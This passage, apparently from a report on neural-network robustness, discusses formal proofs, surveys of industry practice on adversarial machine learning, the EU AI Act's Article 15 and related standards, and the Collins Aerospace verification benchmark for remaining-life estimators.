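Mathematics can settle most of the third claim, but the other three depend on facts about the hospital, its equipment and its patients. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) makes a similar point through three questions: what aspect of performance should stay stable, which disturbances the system must withstand, and where it will operate. A result for one combination of answers may not hold for another.

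A stronger proof can therefore add less than it seems to. If the hospital is 90% sure of each of the four claims, the chance that all four are true could be as low as 60%, because the four 10% chances of error could add up. Making the proof certain raises that minimum to 70%. Measuring how much images from different scanners vary might do as much good for less money.

Even if all four claims hold, a certified answer can be wrong, so the hospital also needs evidence of accuracy on similar patients. A network without any proof may still deserve some trust if other safeguards catch its mistakes. One such safeguard is a doctor who reads every scan independently, though it becomes much weaker if the doctor gets used to agreeing with the network.

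### What firms say they do

The larger surveys of practitioners are several years old. For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they did not secure their machine-learning systems. Five of the 28 claimed a working knowledge of the subject. When asked which attack would harm them most, ten chose tampering with training data and two chose adversarial examples. One security analyst was more worried about phishing and malware, and said that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic".

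The sample included no startups, and 22 of the organisations worked in security-sensitive fields such as banking and healthcare, so firms in general may have been less prepared. Siva Kumar and colleagues also found trust that had little basis. Many security analysts assumed that the algorithms in popular tools such as PyTorch were already secure against manipulation, but a model trained with a well-tested library can still be fragile. Some firms that bought machine learning as a service expected the provider to have dealt with the problem.

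Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry*. Twenty-four (17.3%) said their AI systems had been circumvented, but only five described an attack specific to machine learning. Three of those were evasion, in which altered inputs fool a trained model. One involved job applicants who adapted their applications to the system. The other two were image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, which the respondents doubted were deliberate. The survey therefore contains at most one or two clear cases of evasion, and no sign that anyone used gradients.

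About half the respondents thought an attack within the next year was unlikely. Those who considered evasion irrelevant most often said that outsiders could not reach the input data, that the attack did not fit their application, or that nobody had a motive. These can be good reasons. For example, a firm that controls every input may be right to spend its money elsewhere, provided it has checked who can alter those inputs.

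Organisations had more precautions in place if they had already experienced a circumvention, expected one, or had used AI in production for longer. Their size made no significant difference. The precautions included documentation and incident response plans, so a high count does not mean that a firm tested its networks with adversarial examples. The sample probably overstates awareness, since Grosse and colleagues recruited partly through online communities, including one for a toolbox of adversarial attacks and defences, and several people declined because they felt they knew too little.

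A newer study is too small to show whether much has changed. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a 2023 conference. Concern about attacks was associated with an education in security (p = 0.017) but not with one in machine learning (p = 0.101). The association with security education would not be significant after the usual correction for six such comparisons. Altogether, the surveys measure awareness, incidents and general precautions, and give only indirect evidence of how many firms attack their own networks before release.

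### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act will legally require providers of "high-risk" systems to make them robust. These systems include AI for certain uses, such as recruitment, and AI that serves as a safety component in some regulated products. Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life.

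Paragraph 4 of Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers errors, faults and inconsistencies, and suggests remedies such as backup systems. Paragraph 5 covers attempts to exploit a system's weaknesses, including adversarial examples, which it describes as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". Providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control such attacks "where appropriate". The law therefore treats fog on a camera as a matter of robustness and a deliberately altered image as a matter of cybersecurity, though researchers use "robustness" for both. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) identify shortcomings in these provisions and try to connect the legal terms with those of machine learning.

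Article 15 of the EU AI Act does not specify a perturbation radius, an attack to test against or a minimum score, and it does not require a formal proof. Providers must declare accuracy levels and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use, but the article does not require them to declare accuracy under attack. Fraunhofer FOKUS's compliance guide *Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* turns the requirements into yes-or-no checks, such as whether the provider has completed and recorded robustness tests. A "yes" to that check is weak evidence of robustness unless the record names the attack and the perturbation set.

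These duties do not apply yet. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, last updated in October 2026, the rules for high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

One reason for the delay is that the supporting standards are late. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has cited in its Official Journal, is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard under the act, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

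Three standards will cover accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, the subjects of Article 15 of the EU AI Act. The accuracy standard is in draft as CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework – Part 4*. According to DIN's project page for Part 5, work on the robustness standard began only on 4 August 2026, sixteen months before the first rules for high-risk systems apply. The cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, covers adversarial examples and is further along.

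CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence – Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (prEN 18282, draft of May 2026) has a clause on adversarial testing, which covers the choice of relevant attacks, the design of the tests and what the attacker is assumed to know. Other clauses deal with acceptance criteria and documentation, but none is devoted to formal proofs. A provider that cannot reasonably use a particular technique may choose another and justify the choice in its technical documentation. The draft also states that it offers no guarantee against all possible attacks.

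The draft is planned for publication in January 2027. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that AI standards can skip the final formal vote if the outcome of the earlier consultation is positive. In that case, the committee deals with the comments in the next version, so the first could still contain flaws that reviewers have already pointed out.

### Technical standards and aviation guidance

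The international series ISO/IEC 24029 deals specifically with neural networks. *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks – Part 1* (2021) gives an overview of existing methods. Part 2 (2023), the document discussed here that deals most directly with proofs, explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods for proving robustness properties. An engineer could use it to plan a verification project, but it does not specify which property a hospital or carmaker needs. Part 3, still a draft, presents statistical methods as a way to explore many inputs and reinforce other kinds of assessment.

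The ISO/IEC 24029 series is voluntary. Following it does not create a legal presumption that a system complies with Article 15 of the AI Act, because the only harmonised standard under the Act so far concerns quality management.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a new edition of its attack taxonomy, AI 100-2, in March 2025. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the system's life at which they occur. For adversarial examples, it discusses adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification, along with their limits. The taxonomy gives engineers common terms for describing threats, but it does not set a test that a network must pass. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, cites it together with the MITRE ATLAS catalogue, which lists 84 attack techniques and 32 mitigations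 in version 5.3.0.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act does not apply directly to aircraft systems covered by EU aviation-safety law, although future aviation rules must take its requirements into account. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance for machine learning that assists people or works with them. Under this guidance, an applicant has to define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that the data cover those conditions, test the trained model, analyse its stability, and document each step. Applicants can use formal methods to provide some of this evidence, but they do not have to.

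| Document | Status | Main demand |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Law, applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Appropriate measures, and documented accuracy |
| prEN 18282 | Draft | Adversarial tests and documentation |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Voluntary standard | A method for planning and managing proofs |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Draft | A method for statistical assessment |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Voluntary guidance | None, as it supplies terms and describes defences |
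| EASA guidance | Guidance for applicants | Tests, analysis and documentation, with proofs as an option |

None of the six requires a formal proof for every system. Such a requirement would rule out most large networks, because few of them can be verified. But a proof can be practical for a small network with a clearly defined job.

### The Collins Aerospace networks

Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft systems, supplied the verification competition VNN-COMP with neural networks that estimate the remaining useful life of a mechanical component, such as part of an engine, from sensor readings taken over time. Maintenance staff could use the estimate to decide when to inspect or replace the component. In 2023, Collins and EASA published a joint study of formal methods that used such an estimator as its example.

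An aviation authority needs evidence that the network has no unintended behaviour, which is too vague for a verifier to check. Collins translated the need into three kinds of property. Write f(x) for the estimated life, in flights, given the readings x. With invented numbers, the properties could be:

- **Robustness:** if certain readings change by at most 5%, the estimate changes by at most 10 flights.
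- **Monotonicity:** if the readings change in a way that indicates more wear, the estimate does not rise.
- **Range:** if vibration is above a stated level, the estimate is at most 50 flights.

Suppose the network estimates 120 flights for one set of readings. To prove robustness around those readings, the verifier must show that f(x′) stays between 110 and 130 for every allowed x′. If bound propagation gives limits of 112 and 127, the proof is complete. If it gives 105 and 127, the verifier has to split the problem into cases or look for a real set of readings that gives an estimate below 110. To prove monotonicity, it must show that f(x′) is never above 120 for readings that indicate more wear. Verifiers use the same calculations for image classifiers, but with a margin between classes instead of limits on an estimate. The benchmark was still in use in 2025, when Kaulen and colleagues listed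 it among those that the verifiers CORA and nnenum attempted.

The properties concern noisy sensors and wear, so they are useful even when there is no attacker. But an engineer still has to justify each number and show that the chosen readings indicate wear. The robustness and monotonicity checks also apply only around the readings selected for testing.

A proof of one property can be of little use without proofs of the others. A network that always answers "100 flights" is perfectly robust, and its estimate never rises with wear, but it is useless for planning maintenance. It fails the range property, which requires an answer of 50 or less at high vibration.
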